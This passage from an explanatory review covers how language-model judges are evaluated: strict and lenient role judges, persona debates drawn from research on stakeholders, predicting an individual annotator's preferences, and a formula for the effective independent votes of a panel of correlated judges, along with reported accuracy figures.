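| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The single neutral judge's scores were closest to people's scores on both essays and summaries. When the two roles discussed their scores, the strict judge pulled the final score well below the midpoint of their separate scores. Using different models for the two roles didn't solve this problem.

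Song and colleagues attribute the worse results more to the roles than to the discussion. This explanation fits the size of the errors but not the ranking of the essays. About two-thirds of the loss in rank correlation already occurred when two neutral judges discussed the essays, while a strict judge working alone ranked them almost as well as a neutral one. For the summaries, most of the loss occurred when the judges took on roles.

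### Building judges from what people care about

Telling a judge to be "strict" or "lenient" tells it how harshly to score but not what to look for. *Multi-Agent-as-Judge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead builds personas from research on the people affected. A model reads papers, often based on interviews, and extracts what each group values, with evidence. In one paper on AI reading tools, for example, it finds parents who want questions that stimulate curiosity instead of testing recall. The model turns each concern into a detailed persona. Personas from the same group then debate, and a program averages the groups' scores.

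The researchers compared the results with experts' ratings of 70 questions and answers for children's stories and 102 summaries of medical research. Their judges agreed with the experts more closely than a single judge or ChatEval did on most measures, especially on whether material suited young children. The judges did worse on grammar, perhaps because their personas emphasized education more.

Two further tests help explain the gain. Replacing the detailed personas with one-line roles, such as a preschool teacher, lowered agreement with the experts. Debate improved agreement for 15 of 20 groups, though agreement was already high in some of them. Roles therefore seem more useful when they direct a judge's attention to something people care about than when they only make the judge harsher or kinder. But both sets of material were small, and the experts' ratings can't show whether a simulated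 parent judges as real parents would.

### Predicting one person's judgment

Another way to build a judge is to give it examples of one person's past decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared chatbot replies and had the option of choosing neither. The annotators later watched recordings of their work and explained their reasons aloud. A model was then given up to eight of an annotator's judgments and predicted new ones by the same person.

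The best version was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a judge with no information about the person. Annotators' spoken reasons helped most, while records of what they had clicked and read often made predictions worse. The method was least accurate for people who often chose neither reply or disagreed with the majority, who are also the people an ordinary judge represents worst.

A written description may be a poor substitute for such examples. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges given a user's persona agreed with people about 90% of the time on ordinary requests but only 50% on requests tailored to that user. People agreed with each other only 40% of the time on the tailored requests, although the sample was small. They may have found it as hard as the model did to imagine someone else's preferences.

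*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) found similar uncertainty about which of two answers a described student would prefer. Two of the paper's authors agreed with each other 55% of the time when the judge was least sure and 82% of the time when it was most sure. No students of the kinds described took part, so even high agreement shows only that careful readers interpret a profile the same way.

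### Do several personas count as several opinions?

If five judges all approve a reply, their agreement is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is worth *k* votes if the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but only one vote if the judges always make the same mistakes (*r* = 1).

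Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The panel was correct 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to other panels.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
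|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts combined | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Hossain and colleagues tested language models as judges on a standard set of comparisons. The three leading models were the most accurate, at 91% to 93%, but they shared more of their errors. Adding smaller models to a panel of leading ones made the panel's votes more independent, though not always more accurate.

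These panels varied the model or the prompt, not the persona, so they give only an indirect answer. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If the errors of five personas of one model also had a correlation of 0.53, the five would count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.53), or about 1.6 independent votes, and even a thousand would count as fewer than two. But Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a model increased the correlation on one dataset and not on another, so the supplier can't assume either figure for its own judges.

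Personas can broaden a discussion. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that they made the opinions of all seven models tested more varied, and that a one-sentence description of an occupation usually produced most of the increase. A "consumer lawyer" may raise a point about refunds that a "plumber" overlooks. But if the underlying model misunderstands refund law, both can be wrong, and discussion may spread the mistake.

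The supplier can measure this by having people label a sample of transcripts, then recording each judge's verdicts before the judges discuss them. If the "lawyer" and the "plumber" approve the same bad replies, their agreement on the remaining transcripts should count as little more than one opinion.
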